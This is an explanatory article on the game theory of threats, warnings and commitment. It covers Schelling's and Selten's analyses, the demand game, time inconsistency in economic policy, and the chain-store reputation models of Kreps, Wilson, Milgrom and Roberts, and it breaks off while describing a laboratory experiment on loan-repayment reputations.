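# Threats and Commitment in Bargaining: Why Punishing Past Non-Cooperation Is Hard to Justify

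## What is a threat, and what makes one credible?

In bargaining, a threat is a declared intention to harm another party if it refuses a demand, where carrying out the harm would also leave the party making the threat worse off. The party making the threat is called the threatener, and the other party is the target. Extortion, strikes, price wars and nuclear deterrence all work through threats of this kind.

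The modern theory of threats dates from the late 1950s, when American economists and strategists were trying to understand the nuclear arms race. Its central problem and much of its vocabulary come from the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A threat has to work before the target decides. Once the target has refused, punishing leaves the threatener worse off and cannot reverse the refusal, so a threatener that weighs only the consequences from that point on has no reason to punish. A target that foresees this has no reason to comply. Whether anything else can give the threatener a reason to punish is a question for game theory (the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose), psychology and the philosophy of rational choice.

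### Threats, warnings and promises

In everyday speech, "threat" means two different things. Suppose a landowner tells a trespasser that he will call the police. If the trespasser stays, the landowner will want to call them, so he is only describing his own wishes. Schelling proposed calling this a "warning". If the landowner says instead that he will shoot, he is making a threat, because he would most likely prefer not to shoot when the moment came. Schelling's test for a threat is that the threatener has no incentive to carry out the act "either before the event or after".

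A warning truthfully informs the other party of what the speaker will do. The speaker may still have trouble proving that he means it, but both parties are better off if the warning is heeded. A threatener, by contrast, has to convince the target that he will do something that appears to be against his own interests. The line between the two can shift. If the landowner has already arranged things so that he would have to shoot, his announcement conveys true information about what will follow, so Schelling counts the announcement, taken by itself, as a warning.

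A promise is a pledge to benefit the other party if it acts as one wishes. Like a threat, it commits the speaker to something he would rather not do when the time comes. Branislav Slantchev (2014) explains in *National Security Strategy*, a set of university lectures, that the speaker has to carry out a promise when it succeeds but a threat when it fails. So a promise that is larger than necessary wastes resources, while a threat that is larger than necessary uses no extra resources if it works. Schelling thought a threat could be too big only if its size made it hard to believe.

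Promises also have a natural enforcer, since the person who receives one wants it kept. Schelling's example is a corporation's legal "right" to be sued, which lets it borrow money even though it looks like a burden. Threats have no such enforcer, because the target would release the threatener at once. A pledge that the target can cancel therefore cannot make a threat credible.

### The demand game

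In *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*, the mathematician Bill Casselman retells the story of a 1958 New York bank robbery. A woman passed the teller a note that demanded cash and threatened to throw acid in his face. A glass of colourless liquid stood on the ledge. The teller could comply or resist, and if he resisted, the woman could carry out her threat or drop it. He handed over $3,420. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he first gave in 1959, Daniel Ellsberg (1968) used the same four options as a general model of coercion: the victim complies or resists, and the threatener punishes or accepts.

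The demand game puts numbers on this structure. The first number in each pair is the threatener's payoff and the second is the target's:

- The target complies: (5, −3).
- The target refuses and the threatener lets it pass: (0, 0).
- The target refuses and the threatener punishes: (−1, −6).

The threatener first announces that it will punish a refusal. The target then either complies, which ends the game, or refuses. If it refuses, the threatener sees the refusal and decides whether to punish, and after that the two never meet again. Both know all the payoffs, and the announcement changes none of them.

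The payoffs include everything each party cares about. If the threatener enjoyed revenge or feared for its reputation, its payoff for punishing would already reflect that and would not be −1. Several proposed solutions to the problem of threats amount to claiming that −1 is the wrong payoff.

### Why the threat fails

In game theory, a strategy is a plan that covers every situation in which a player might have to choose. The target has two strategies, to comply or to refuse. The threatener also has two, to punish a refusal or to leave it unpunished.

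| | Threatener plans to punish a refusal | Threatener plans to let a refusal pass |
|---|---|---|
| **Target complies** | (5, −3) | (5, −3) |
| **Target refuses** | (−1, −6) | (0, 0) |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is the best available against the others' strategies. Roger Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, gives the usual reason why the concept matters. If everyone believed a prediction that was not a Nash equilibrium, at least one player would do better by acting otherwise, making the prediction wrong.

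The demand game has a Nash equilibrium in which the threat works. The threatener plans to punish a refusal, and the target complies. The target cannot gain by switching, since refusal would bring −6 instead of −3. The threatener cannot gain either, because it receives 5 under either plan when the target complies. The opposite outcome, in which the target refuses and the threatener plans to let it pass, is also a Nash equilibrium.

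The table leaves out the order of moves, so it does not show a problem with the first of these equilibria. The plan to punish looks harmless only as long as nobody carries it out. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) explains more generally that Nash equilibrium requires choices to be optimal only along the path that play actually follows, so an equilibrium can rest on threats that the threatener would never carry out.

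Backward induction corrects this by starting from the last decision in the game, working out what the player would do there, and then moving back one step at a time, taking the later choices as settled. In the demand game, the threatener makes the last decision, after the target refuses. Punishing gives the threatener −1 and letting the matter pass gives 0, so the threatener lets it pass. One step earlier, the target therefore chooses between −3 for complying and 0 for refusing, so it refuses. The outcome is (0, 0), the same as if the threatener had said nothing.

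The German economist Reinhard Selten turned this reasoning into a formal requirement in 1965. A subgame is, roughly, what remains of a game from some decision point onwards. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the strategies are best replies to one another in every subgame, including those the players never reach. In the demand game, the subgame after a refusal has a single decision, and "punish" is not the best choice there, so the equilibrium in which the threat works is not subgame perfect.

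In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), Selten gave the 1965 idea its present name and kept the word "perfect" for a stricter concept, which allows for a tiny probability that players make mistakes. This stricter concept also rules out the threat. If there is even a slight chance that the target refuses by accident, a plan to punish refusal leaves the threatener slightly worse off on average, with no offsetting gain.

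In a game that Slantchev analyses, the outcome depends on what the challenger would do at the last move. The challenger can start a crisis, the defender can resist or give in, and a challenger who meets resistance can attack or back down. If there is no crisis, both get 0. If the defender gives in, the challenger gets 10 and the defender −10. If the challenger backs down, the challenger gets −10 and the defender 10. A weak challenger would get −12 from attacking, so it would back down. By backward induction, the defender would therefore resist, and the challenger never starts the crisis. A tough challenger would get −1 from attacking, and the defender −15. This challenger would attack, so the defender would give in, and the challenger starts the crisis. Both challengers can say "resist and I attack", but by Schelling's test this is a threat from the weak one and a warning from the tough one.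 The two versions of the game have the same Nash equilibria in which neither side randomises, so those equilibria do not show whether the challenger would carry out the attack.

### How likely does punishment have to be?

A threat is credible if the target has good reason to expect that the threatener will carry it out after a refusal. In the bare demand game, the target has no such reason. Real targets usually know less than the target in that game. The bank teller could not know what the woman at his window stood to lose by throwing the acid, and a target in his position has to estimate how likely the threatener is to act.

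Let *p* be the target's estimate of the chance that it will be punished if it refuses. Refusing is then worth *p* × (−6) + (1 − *p*) × 0, or −6*p*, and complying is worth −3. The target does better by complying when −3 > −6*p*, or *p* > 1/2. At *p* = 1/2, it is indifferent.

The threshold is the cost of complying divided by the cost of suffering the punishment, here 3/6, or 1/2. Ellsberg called it the critical risk. In Casselman's illustration, the damage to the victim is 0 for an unpunished refusal, 20 for compliance and 100 for punishment, so the critical risk is 1/5. Schelling's equivalent formula is 1/(1 + *X*), where the target gets 1 from an unpunished refusal, 0 from complying and −*X* from punishment. On that scale, the demand game has *X* = 1, which again gives 1/2. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Ellsberg (1960) also applied the idea outside extortion, to nuclear war,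 asking how likely an American first strike would have to seem before Soviet leaders preferred to strike first.

A threatener can lower the threshold by raising the punishment or by asking for less. If punishment reduced the target's payoff by 12, a chance above 1/4 would be enough. But this helps only if the target already thinks the threatener might punish. A harsher punishment doesn't change the threatener's own payoffs, which are still −1 for punishing and 0 for not punishing. A target that has worked through the backward induction therefore puts *p* at zero, and a punishment of 6,000 is no more effective against it than one of 6.

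Comparing the two parties' losses does not settle whether a threat is believable, even when the target would lose six times as much as the threatener. Schelling made this argument against a standard textbook of his day, Luce and Raiffa's *Games and Decisions*, which held that a threat is believable when it would hurt the target more than the threatener. If the target believes the threat, it compares −3 with −6, and the threatener's loss does not affect that comparison. If the target does not believe the threat, it refuses. Both points would hold if the threatener stood to lose 60 instead of 1. The size of that loss can still matter indirectly, because a punishment that hurts the threatener more may be harder to make believable.

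### Deterrence and compellence

Deterrence is the use of a threat to keep the target from doing something. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling coined the word "compellence" for the use of a threat to make the target do something. The demand game covers both, since "comply" can mean holding back or acting.

In practice, deterrence and compellence differ in who has to move first. A driver who parks across a road deters others from coming through and can then wait, because a collision happens only if they drive into him. Someone who wants to make him leave has to drive at him, fast enough that only the parked driver can prevent the crash. Compellence also needs a deadline. A deterrent threat has to be carried out when the target does what was forbidden, but if a demand to do something has no deadline, there is never a moment at which the target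 has clearly refused.

For the same reason, compellent punishment, such as a blockade, often starts before the target has made a final decision and continues until the target gives in. This pressure can still influence the target, who can end it by complying, so the threatener may have a forward-looking reason to keep it up. In the strict sense, a threat has failed when the target has already refused and the only question left is whether to punish.

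Either kind of threat needs a believable assurance that compliance will spare the target, because otherwise the target has no reason to comply. This assurance is easier to give in the demand game than it usually is in life. Punishing a target that has complied would leave the threatener worse off, so the same loss that undermines the threat supports the assurance. But the game leaves out the possibility of a second demand after the first. Schelling notes that ordinary blackmailers have trouble assuring their targets that they won't make one. He also notes that compellent assurances are generally harder to demonstrate in advance than deterrent ones, which the threatener confirms every day that it does nothing.

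### What commitment changes

A commitment is a step taken in advance that removes the option of not punishing, or makes that option worse for the threatener. Suppose the threatener can guarantee, before the target chooses, that it will punish a refusal, and the target knows this. The target gets −3 if it complies and −6 if it refuses, so it complies. The threatener gets 5 and avoids the loss of 1 from punishing.

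A commitment does not have to make punishment certain. A threatener gets 0 if it lets a refusal pass and −1 if it punishes. If it arranges to lose 2 whenever it lets a refusal pass, that option yields −2, and punishing becomes the better choice. Backward induction then predicts compliance. A forfeit of only 0.5 would not change the threatener's choice, because −0.5 is still better than −1. The threatener can also commit to punishing with some probability, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out that a high enough probability is sufficient to deter. In the demand game, any probability above 1/2 is enough.

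The commitment has to be conditional, because a threatener bound to punish whatever happens gives the target no reason to comply. The threatener must decide how it will respond to the target's move, and make that commitment known, before the target acts. Schelling observed that a threatener who expects the threat to succeed has an incentive to bind itself in this way, even though it has none to carry out the punishment, since the more certain the punishment is, the less likely the threatener is to have to inflict it. The risk is that the target refuses anyway, by mistake or because its payoffs are not what the threatener supposed, and the threatener then has to carry out a punishment it would prefer to call off.

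## Why would a rational agent not punish a refusal that has already happened?

The idea that a sensible person does not punish merely because of the past is much older than game theory. In Plato's *Protagoras* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924), the teacher Protagoras argues that nobody who punishes with reason does so for the past offence, since punishment cannot undo it. Such a person punishes to deter the offender, and others who see the punishment, from doing wrong in future. He likens punishing for the offence itself to the "unreasoning vengeance" of a wild beast.

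Protagoras's rational punisher can influence future behavior, because the offender might offend again and other people are watching. The threatener in the demand game has no such reason to punish, because it will never meet this target again and its payoff of −1 for punishing already includes anything onlookers might do in response.

### The argument step by step

Applied to the demand game, the argument has seven premises and two conclusions:

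1. The target has refused, and its refusal is final.
2. Nothing the threatener does now can cause the refusal not to have happened.
3. Punishing costs the threatener 1.
4. Punishing brings the threatener nothing that it values in return.
5. Whenever a rational agent has to choose, it picks the act with the best effects from then on.
6. Therefore, a rational threatener does not punish.
7. The target knows the threatener's payoffs and knows that it is rational, so it can work all this out before it answers the demand.
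8. The target prefers an unpunished refusal (0) to compliance (−3).
9. Therefore, the target refuses.

This is the reasoning behind the subgame-perfect outcome. The conclusion about the threatener does not depend on the conclusion about the target. A bank teller's uncertainty about a robber may make the robber's threat work, but it gives the robber no reason to punish the teller for refusing.

The argument also holds for an unselfish threatener. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham called all punishment an evil in itself and would allow it only where it was expected to prevent a greater one. Bentham counted everyone's losses, including those of the person punished. In the demand game, the threatener loses 1 by punishing and the target loses 6, for a total loss of 7. A threatener that cared about the target would therefore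 have even less reason to punish than a selfish one.

A threat influences a target through its expectation of punishment, and a target that has already refused formed that expectation before it chose. Punishing it now comes too late to affect that choice, even if threats would never work unless threateners carried them out. Schelling wrote in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence*, that inflicting suffering "gains nothing and saves nothing directly". It can only make people act to avoid it, so they have to see it coming and have a way out, which the target no longer has after a final refusal.

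### What happens after a threat fails

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling described the stage after a threat has failed but before the punishment is carried out. The threat then has no purpose because it can no longer deter. Only a commitment, if the threatener has made one, can still motivate the threatener to punish, and both sides would now like to undo that commitment.

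Suppose the threatener has arranged to lose 2 if it lets a refusal pass, and the target refuses anyway. The threatener will then punish, which leaves it with −1 and the target with −6. Both would get 0 if they could cancel the arrangement, but they may disagree about how to cancel it. The target would gain from any deal that left it with more than −6, and the threatener would gain even if it paid the target a little under 1. Schelling made the same point without numbers, noting that both sides want to undo the commitment but that different ways of undoing it lead to different outcomes.

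Undoing a commitment also takes more than ignoring it. If the threatener has staked its reputation on punishing, the two sides have to find a way to separate the threat from that reputation, which may include its reputation with the target. Schelling thought they might be unable to do this, even though both would benefit.

A vague threat can be weak from the start, because the target can foresee that after a refusal both sides will look for an interpretation under which no punishment is due. Schelling therefore advised threateners to leave as little room for judgment as possible and to tie the threat to visible acts, even if the choice of act is somewhat arbitrary. For example, a threat might penalise people for carrying weapons instead of for using them.

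A 1989 coal strike in Virginia led to a dispute of this kind, which reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994). A trial judge had ordered the miners' union to stop unlawful strike activities such as blocking the entrances to company sites. The judge then announced a fine of $100,000 for every further violent breach of the order and $20,000 for every non-violent one. Between June and December, the court found more than 400 breaches and imposed over $64 million in fines. The union and the companies then settled and agreed that the fines should be cancelled. Even the two counties due to receive part of the money supported this. The judge cancelled the $12 million owed to the companies but refused to cancel the remaining $52 million, which was owed to the state and the counties.

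Virginia's highest court upheld the refusal, citing the dignity of the law and public respect for the judiciary, a reason that concerns later cases. A court has other orders to enforce, and the judge gave up nothing by keeping the fines in place, so neither was in the threatener's position in the demand game. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision on a different ground, holding that the fines were criminal penalties and that the union had been entitled to a jury trial.

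### Threats that come too late or never arrive

A failed threat at least existed when the target chose. Schelling observed that a target's best defence is to act before anyone makes the threat, because the other side then has neither an incentive nor a commitment to retaliate. In the demand game, if a threatener learned of a final refusal before it had announced anything, binding itself to punish would gain it nothing and commit it to losing 1.

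A target that cannot act early enough may be able to commit itself instead. In Schelling's example, a traffic officer carries a pad of numbered tickets that nobody can erase. The officer writes down the licence number before speaking to the driver, which makes any threat from the driver pointless. But if the driver had committed himself to a threat first, the officer's commitment would only ensure that both of them suffered.

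A threat also works only if the target receives it. Schelling suggested a law requiring the immediate confinement of a kidnapping victim's friends and relatives, which would leave the kidnapper with nobody to demand a ransom from. He admitted that the idea was perhaps impractical. But being out of reach helps only if the threatener knows about it before committing. If the threatener has already committed, a target that misses the message may suffer a punishment it never had a chance to avoid.

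Bentham had made both points about criminal law. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, he listed cases in which punishment cannot be effective, including those where the lawmaker sets the penalty only after the act and those where the person it should influence never learns of it.

### Why the threatener's best plan changes

Before the target answers, the threatener may have a good reason to bind itself to punish. Suppose that it can do so, and that the binding threat works with probability *q*. Even if punishment is certain to follow a refusal, *q* may be less than 1, for instance because the message might go astray. The threatener gets 5 if the threat works and −1 if it fails, so on average binding itself is worth

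5*q* − (1 − *q*) = 6*q* − 1.

Making no threat is worth 0, so binding is better when *q* is greater than 1/6. (This threshold is for the threatener and concerns the chance that the target complies, while the earlier threshold of 1/2 applied to the target's estimate of the chance of punishment.) More generally, if the threatener gains *G* from compliance and loses *C* by punishing, the threshold is *C*/(*G* + *C*). If it lost 5 by punishing instead of 1, the threat would have to work more than half the time.

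After a refusal, the threat's probability of success, *q*, no longer matters. Punishing is worth −1 and letting the matter pass is worth 0.

Both calculations can be right, as an example with 100 separate threateners shows. Each faces a different target once, and *q* is 0.9. If all of them bind themselves, about 90 receive 5 and about 10 have to punish, for a total of about 440. Each of those 10 would gain 1 by dropping the punishment. But if every threatener were free to drop it, and the targets knew this, all 100 targets would refuse and the total would be 0.

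The threatener's preferences are the same before and after the refusal, and it always knew the target might refuse, but the refusal changes what it can still affect. Beforehand, the threatener's choice between two plans influences what the target does. Afterwards, the target has already acted, so punishing would only leave the threatener worse off. The threatener would do best if the target believed punishment was certain while the threatener secretly remained free not to punish. With *q* at 0.9, it would then get 4.5 on average instead of 4.4, but only if the target did not find out.

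### The same problem in economic policy

Economists call this kind of conflict time inconsistency. A plan that is best when an agent makes it is no longer the one the agent would choose when the time comes to carry it out. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), the standard account, gives an example that closely resembles a failed threat. A government does not want people to build houses on a flood plain and would prefer not to spend money on flood protection. If people were sure it would never build dams and levees there, they would not live on the plain. But once the houses are there, the government's best choice is to protect them. People foresee this, so they build, and the government then pays for the levees.

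Patents raise the same problem, but with a promise instead of a threat. Once an invention exists, society does best if everyone can use it freely. But if inventors expected the government to withhold patent protection once they had invented something, they would have less reason to invest in inventing.

Kydland and Prescott state the general problem for two periods. People make a decision in the first period, partly on the basis of the policy they expect in the second. A policymaker who waits until the second period treats their decision as given and picks the best policy from there. A policymaker who could settle the policy in advance would also have to count

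(the effect of the later policy on the earlier decision) × (the effect of the earlier decision on welfare).

The two policymakers generally choose differently unless this product is zero. In the demand game, the corresponding quantity is 5, the threatener's gain when the prospect of punishment turns a refusal into compliance. This gain counts in favour of planning to punish, but it is gone by the time the threatener has to act.

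Their main example is inflation. In their model, unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected. Suppose the natural rate is 5 per cent, each point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by one point, and the government wants to minimise the sum of the squares of the two rates. If people expect no inflation, the government does best by creating 2.5 per cent, which cuts unemployment to 2.5 per cent. People who understand this will not expect zero. Their expectations are correct only when they expect 5 per cent inflation and the government delivers it. Unemployment is then back at 5 per cent. A government that had to keep prices stable would have the same unemployment and no inflation.

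Kydland and Prescott point out that the government in such cases considers the whole future each time it chooses, so it is not being short-sighted. But nothing makes later policymakers take account of how expectations of their policy affected earlier decisions. Kydland and Prescott therefore propose a rule that removes policymakers' discretion. They do not suggest that policymakers who remain free to choose would stick to the original plan, so their analysis gives a reason to bind oneself in advance but no reason to punish when one is free not to.

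Threats also differ from economic policy in who benefits from binding. Stokey (2003) stresses in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that Kydland and Prescott found the problem even in a society of identical households. In such a society, a government that could bind itself to the better plan could make everyone better off. In the demand game, binding changes the outcome from (0, 0) to (5, −3), so the threatener gains at the target's expense.

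### Acts that resemble punishment

An agent may have good reason to harm a target after a refusal if the harm serves a present aim, such as recovering a loss, disabling an attacker or pressuring a target that can still give in. For example, if the threatener could seize goods worth 2 while punishing, its payoff would be 1 instead of −1, and it would want to punish. By Schelling's test, its announcement would then have been a warning rather than a threat.

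The same act can serve either purpose, as in Schelling's example of jail. Authorities who want to keep criminals off the streets succeed by locking up as many of them as possible, while authorities who want to deter crime with the prospect of jail succeed when they have to lock up very few. Nuclear retaliation is a punishment that serves no present aim. Schelling wrote that killing a hundred million people in the Soviet Union would be useless for stopping a Soviet attack, especially if the United States did it afterwards.

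American courts distinguish between coercion, compensation and punishment when someone disobeys a court order. A judge can jail a person until they comply, or fine them for each day they do not. These penalties are coercive because the person can end them by obeying. A judge can also order a payment to compensate the other side for its losses. A fixed sentence for a completed act of disobedience is punitive, because nothing the person does can shorten it. In one case, a Virginia judge called a union's fines coercive because the court had announced them in advance. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, because ordinary criminal penalties are also announced in advance and the union could do nothing to remove a fine once the court had imposed it. Nor were the fines compensatory, since the judge had not tried to match them to the damage.

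International law allows a state to put pressure on another state that has wronged it, but not to punish it. The International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) covers countermeasures, in which the injured state temporarily stops meeting some of its obligations to the other state. The Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, describes these as inducement, "not punishment". The injured state should choose measures it can reverse, and it must end them once the other state has stopped the wrongful conduct and made reparation.

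Countermeasures can, however, continue after the wrongful conduct has ended if the responsible state still refuses to make reparation. The International Law Commission reasoned that a state could otherwise escape them by stopping, however serious the breach had been. Although the original act is over, pressure can still change the refusal to make reparation. In the demand game, a past refusal creates no such continuing obligation.

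One way to tell whether an agent is punishing for the past is to ask whether it would still act if the target had compensated for every loss, could do no further harm and could no longer change its answer. This is hard to establish in practice because, as Schelling noted, the motives for violence are often mixed. A state that bombs an enemy city after one of its own is attacked may want to weaken the enemy, discourage the next raid and take revenge at the same time. People and states often retaliate, but that does not by itself show that they had a reason to punish what was already done.

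### Assumptions behind the argument

The argument against punishing rests on four assumptions about the threatener. Anyone who thinks a rational threatener would punish a final refusal has to reject at least one of them.

- The threatener has no later dealings that punishment could improve, either with this target or with anyone who hears about it. Those who appeal to reputation or repeated dealings reject this. In their view, punishing now can bring compliance later, and that may be worth more than the cost.
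- The threatener has no taste for revenge and does not value punishment as justice. If it did, −1 would be the wrong payoff.
- The threatener has not bound itself beforehand, so it can still let the refusal pass at no cost.
- The threatener judges acts one at a time by their effects. This is the approach of causal decision theory, the view that one should choose the act whose effects, from now on, are expected to be best. Some philosophers hold that a rational agent should instead judge whole plans or policies, among them David Gauthier, who examined a version of this argument about nuclear deterrence and rejected its conclusion.

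Rejecting any of the first three changes the threatener's payoffs or options, which may give a forward-looking agent an ordinary reason to punish. Rejecting the fourth is more radical, because a threatener with no stake in the future, no desire for revenge and nothing forcing it to punish could then still rationally choose −1 over 0.

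## Do later dealings make punishment worth its cost?

Few real threateners deal with only one target. A protection racket visits every shop on a street, and each shopkeeper hears what happened next door. Punishing one refusal may therefore gain the threatener more than it loses. If the threatener loses 1 by punishing one target, but gains 5 because the punishment makes just one later target comply, it has a net gain of 4. Even Plato's Protagoras would accept this kind of punishment, because it aims to influence what people do next.

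Economists had long relied on this idea informally, but in 1978 Reinhard Selten showed that it fails in what looks like the most natural model.

### The chain-store paradox

In Selten's game, a chain store has a branch in each of 20 towns. Each town has one potential competitor, and the competitors decide one after another whether to open a shop. If a competitor enters, the store can either share the market or start a price war. Everyone sees every decision, and each competitor gets only one chance to enter. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, lists the payoffs for one town:

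| | Competitor | Chain store |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor enters, store shares | 2 | 2 |
| Competitor enters, store fights | 0 | 0 |
| Competitor stays out | 1 | 5 |

In terms of the demand game, staying out is compliance, entering is refusal, and a price war is punishment. The store earns 2 less from a price war than from sharing the market, and 3 more when a competitor stays out than when they share it. The store wants to maximize its total earnings across all 20 towns.

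Fighting early seems like the obvious choice for the store. Trockel (1986), in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, supposes that the store fights the first seven competitors and that the next nine then stay away. Those nine towns alone bring in 45, more than the 40 the store would get by sharing in all 20 towns.

Backward induction gives a different answer. In town 20, the store has no later competitors to deter, so it would share the market if the competitor entered, and the competitor therefore enters. In town 19, a price war would make sense only if it could change what happens in town 20. It can't, so the store would share there too, and that competitor also enters. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to town 1. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, all 20 competitors enter, the store never fights, and it earns 40.

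Selten accepted the induction argument but admitted that in the store's place he would fight the early entrants, and he expected this to work. He explained this by the limits of human reasoning. People decide partly by routine and partly by imagining how events might unfold, and only sometimes by formal reasoning, so a person can understand the induction and still not act on it.

Oddly, the induction also implies that competitors should ignore the store's past behavior. Even if the store has fought all seven competitors so far, the eighth should still be sure that it will share this time, because the argument depends only on the remaining towns. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, observe that no number of price wars could make the competitor less sure of this, even though the competitor expected never to see one.

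Trockel tried to remove the paradox without adding doubt about the store's payoffs. In his version, the store chooses its response in each town before the competitor decides, and the competitor does not see that choice. Trockel considers this equivalent to Selten's game because the response takes effect only if the competitor enters. Deterrence then becomes an equilibrium that passes the usual tests. But his change removes the decision that makes threats puzzling, which is the store's choice between fighting and sharing when it knows a competitor has already entered.

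### What a small doubt changes

Rosenthal questioned whether anyone treats another person's rationality as certain. He described a game in which Player 1 can take a sure sum or let Player 2 choose between two outcomes: $1 million for Player 1 and $1 for Player 2, or nothing for both. A rational Player 2 takes the dollar. Yet when Rosenthal told people that Player 2 was sensible and would stay anonymous, they would all accept a sure sum of less than $1 million. He argued that players should attach probabilities to each other's later moves. He also argued, without working out the details, that in the chain-store game small doubts could build up from the last town backwards until most competitors stayed out.

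*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) models a monopolist facing entrants who are unsure of its payoffs. The monopolist gets *a* if an entrant stays out, 0 if it lets an entry pass and −1 if it fights. The entrant gets 0 if it stays out, *b* if it enters unopposed and *b* − 1 if the monopolist fights. The demand game has this form, with *a* = 5 and *b* = 1/2. Adding 3 to each of the target's payoffs and dividing by 6 turns −3, 0 and −6 into 0, 1/2 and −1/2, without changing any of its choices. *b* is Ellsberg's critical risk.

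Now suppose there is a small chance *p* that the threatener is "strong", meaning that it would rather punish a refusal than let it pass. Otherwise it is "weak" and has the usual payoff of −1 for punishing. Only the threatener knows its type. The targets meet it one at a time, and each sees everything that happened before.

A weak threatener would let the last target's refusal pass, so the chance of punishment is *p*, and the target complies if *p* is greater than *b*.

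With two targets left, a weak threatener may want to punish the first to look strong to the second. Suppose *p* is less than *b*. If a weak threatener always punished, the last target would learn nothing from a punishment and would still refuse, so the threatener would lose 1 and gain nothing. If a weak threatener never punished, a single punishment would prove strength, so it could gain 5 by giving up 1. In equilibrium, it therefore punishes just often enough that a punishment raises the last target's estimate to exactly *b*. By Bayes' rule, the estimate after a punishment is *p* divided by the total chance of punishment, so that total chance must be *p*/*b*. The first target complies if *p*/*b* is greater than *b*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *b*².

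Each additional round multiplies the threshold by *b* again. A target with *n* rounds left, counting its own, complies if

*p* > *b*^*n*.

In the demand game, the threshold is 1/2 for the last target, 1/4 with two rounds left and 1/8 with three. With ten rounds left, it is 1/1,024, just under 0.001. So if the targets believe there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the threatener likes to punish, every target complies while ten or more rounds remain. With more than ten rounds left, even a weak threatener would certainly punish a refusal. With exactly ten left, the total chance of punishment is about 0.51, just enough to make the target comply.

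The first 11 of 20 targets would comply. A weak threatener would expect to earn 55, compared with 0 if everyone knew it was weak. Selten's payoffs also give *b* = 1/2, so 11 of the 20 competitors would stay out, and the store would expect to earn 73 instead of 40.

These targets comply because punishing would be the threatener's best choice. Suppose the first of the 20 refuses by mistake. If a weak threatener doesn't punish, everyone learns that it is weak, and it earns nothing from then on. If it punishes, it loses 1, but the next ten targets comply, so it expects to end up with 49. A threatener that considers only the future effects of its act would therefore punish.

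The threatener's reputation starts to fail near the end of the game. Kreps and Wilson trace this for *p* = 1/10. With four rounds left, the target complies because 1/10 is greater than 1/16. With three left, the target refuses, and in the demand game the chance of punishment is 0.4. If the threatener lets the refusal pass, the last two targets refuse without risk. If it punishes, the next target's estimate rises to 1/4. That target is then indifferent and complies one time in five. Compliance gains the threatener 5, so this chance is worth 1, the same amount it lost by punishing.

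Milgrom and Roberts reached a similar result with a different kind of doubt. In their model, the established firm always loses in the short run by fighting, but entrants think it might be following a fixed rule, such as fighting every entrant or sharing with every entrant. Even when the probability of such rules is close to zero, the chance that the firm deters entry stays well above zero, while the chance that it ever has to fight shrinks towards zero.

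Kreps and Wilson credit Paul Milgrom with observing that reputation can work even if every entrant knows the monopolist is weak, as long as the entrants are not sure that the others know it too. The monopolist may then fight to influence those it believes are still uncertain. Selten's induction requires common knowledge of the payoffs, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

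### How much the answer depends on the doubt

A small doubt makes a large difference, but the result also depends on what the doubt is about. Kreps and Wilson suspected that a theorist could obtain almost any result by choosing the right kind of initial uncertainty, and noted that game theory does not help with that choice. For instance, if entrants think the monopolist might be able to commit itself but can observe its commitments only imperfectly, the reputation effect can break down, so that every competitor enters again.

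Their basic model also makes a reputation fragile. One unpunished refusal proves that the threatener is weak, and nothing it does later can change that. Kreps and Wilson acknowledged that this fragility makes reputation more powerful in the model. If targets could blame an unpunished refusal on bad luck or a clerical error, the threatener would lose less by being lenient.

A target that expects to meet the threatener again may want its own reputation for stubbornness. Kreps and Wilson analyse repeated meetings between the same two parties, each of which has a small chance of being stubborn. A stubborn target refuses even when punishment is certain. An ordinary target can imitate one by refusing and accepting the punishment for a while, and an ordinary threatener can imitate a stubborn threatener by continuing to punish. The result is a war of attrition, in which both lose until one gives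 in.

In a continuous-time version of this game, a formula determines which side has the advantage. With the demand game's payoffs, the two sides are evenly matched when the probability that the target is stubborn equals the probability that the threatener is strong raised to the power 0.2. If the threatener has a 0.001 probability of being strong, the target would need about a 0.25 probability of being stubborn to match it. If the target's probability were also only 0.001, it would give in at the start more than 99 per cent of the time. The threatener has the advantage because it loses 1 per round of fighting for the prospect of gaining 5 per round later, while the target loses 3 per round, compared with complying, for the prospect of saving 3 per round later.

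### Evidence from business and the laboratory

Milgrom and Roberts list several industries in which established firms seem to have fought new rivals to discourage others from entering. In the early twentieth century, government studies in Britain and the United States found that shipping companies used "fighting ships" to undercut new rivals. When Procter & Gamble brought its Folger's coffee to the eastern United States, fierce price wars with Maxwell House may have helped persuade Procter & Gamble not to enter New York City. It is hard to tell whether a firm that cut its prices was thinking about future entrants, as Milgrom and Roberts acknowledge about shipping.

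The American Sugar Refining Company, the firm at the centre of the Sugar Trust, provides more direct evidence. It sold sugar below cost after rivals entered the market, but only when it could do so relatively cheaply. Although these price wars strengthened its reputation for being willing to fight, their clearest effect was to lower the price of buying new and small competitors. Cheaper acquisitions were a direct payoff, so the company was not relying on reputation alone.

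Laboratory experiments let researchers control the payoffs. *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model* (Camerer and Weigelt, 1988) tested a reputation for repaying loans rather than for punishing. In each of eight rounds, a lender decided whether to lend, and the borrower then decided whether to repay. Most borrowers earned more by keeping the money, but the experimenters gave a small, known share of them payoffs that made repaying better. In theory, borrowers who would rather keep the money should still repay in the early rounds, then default more often as the end approaches.

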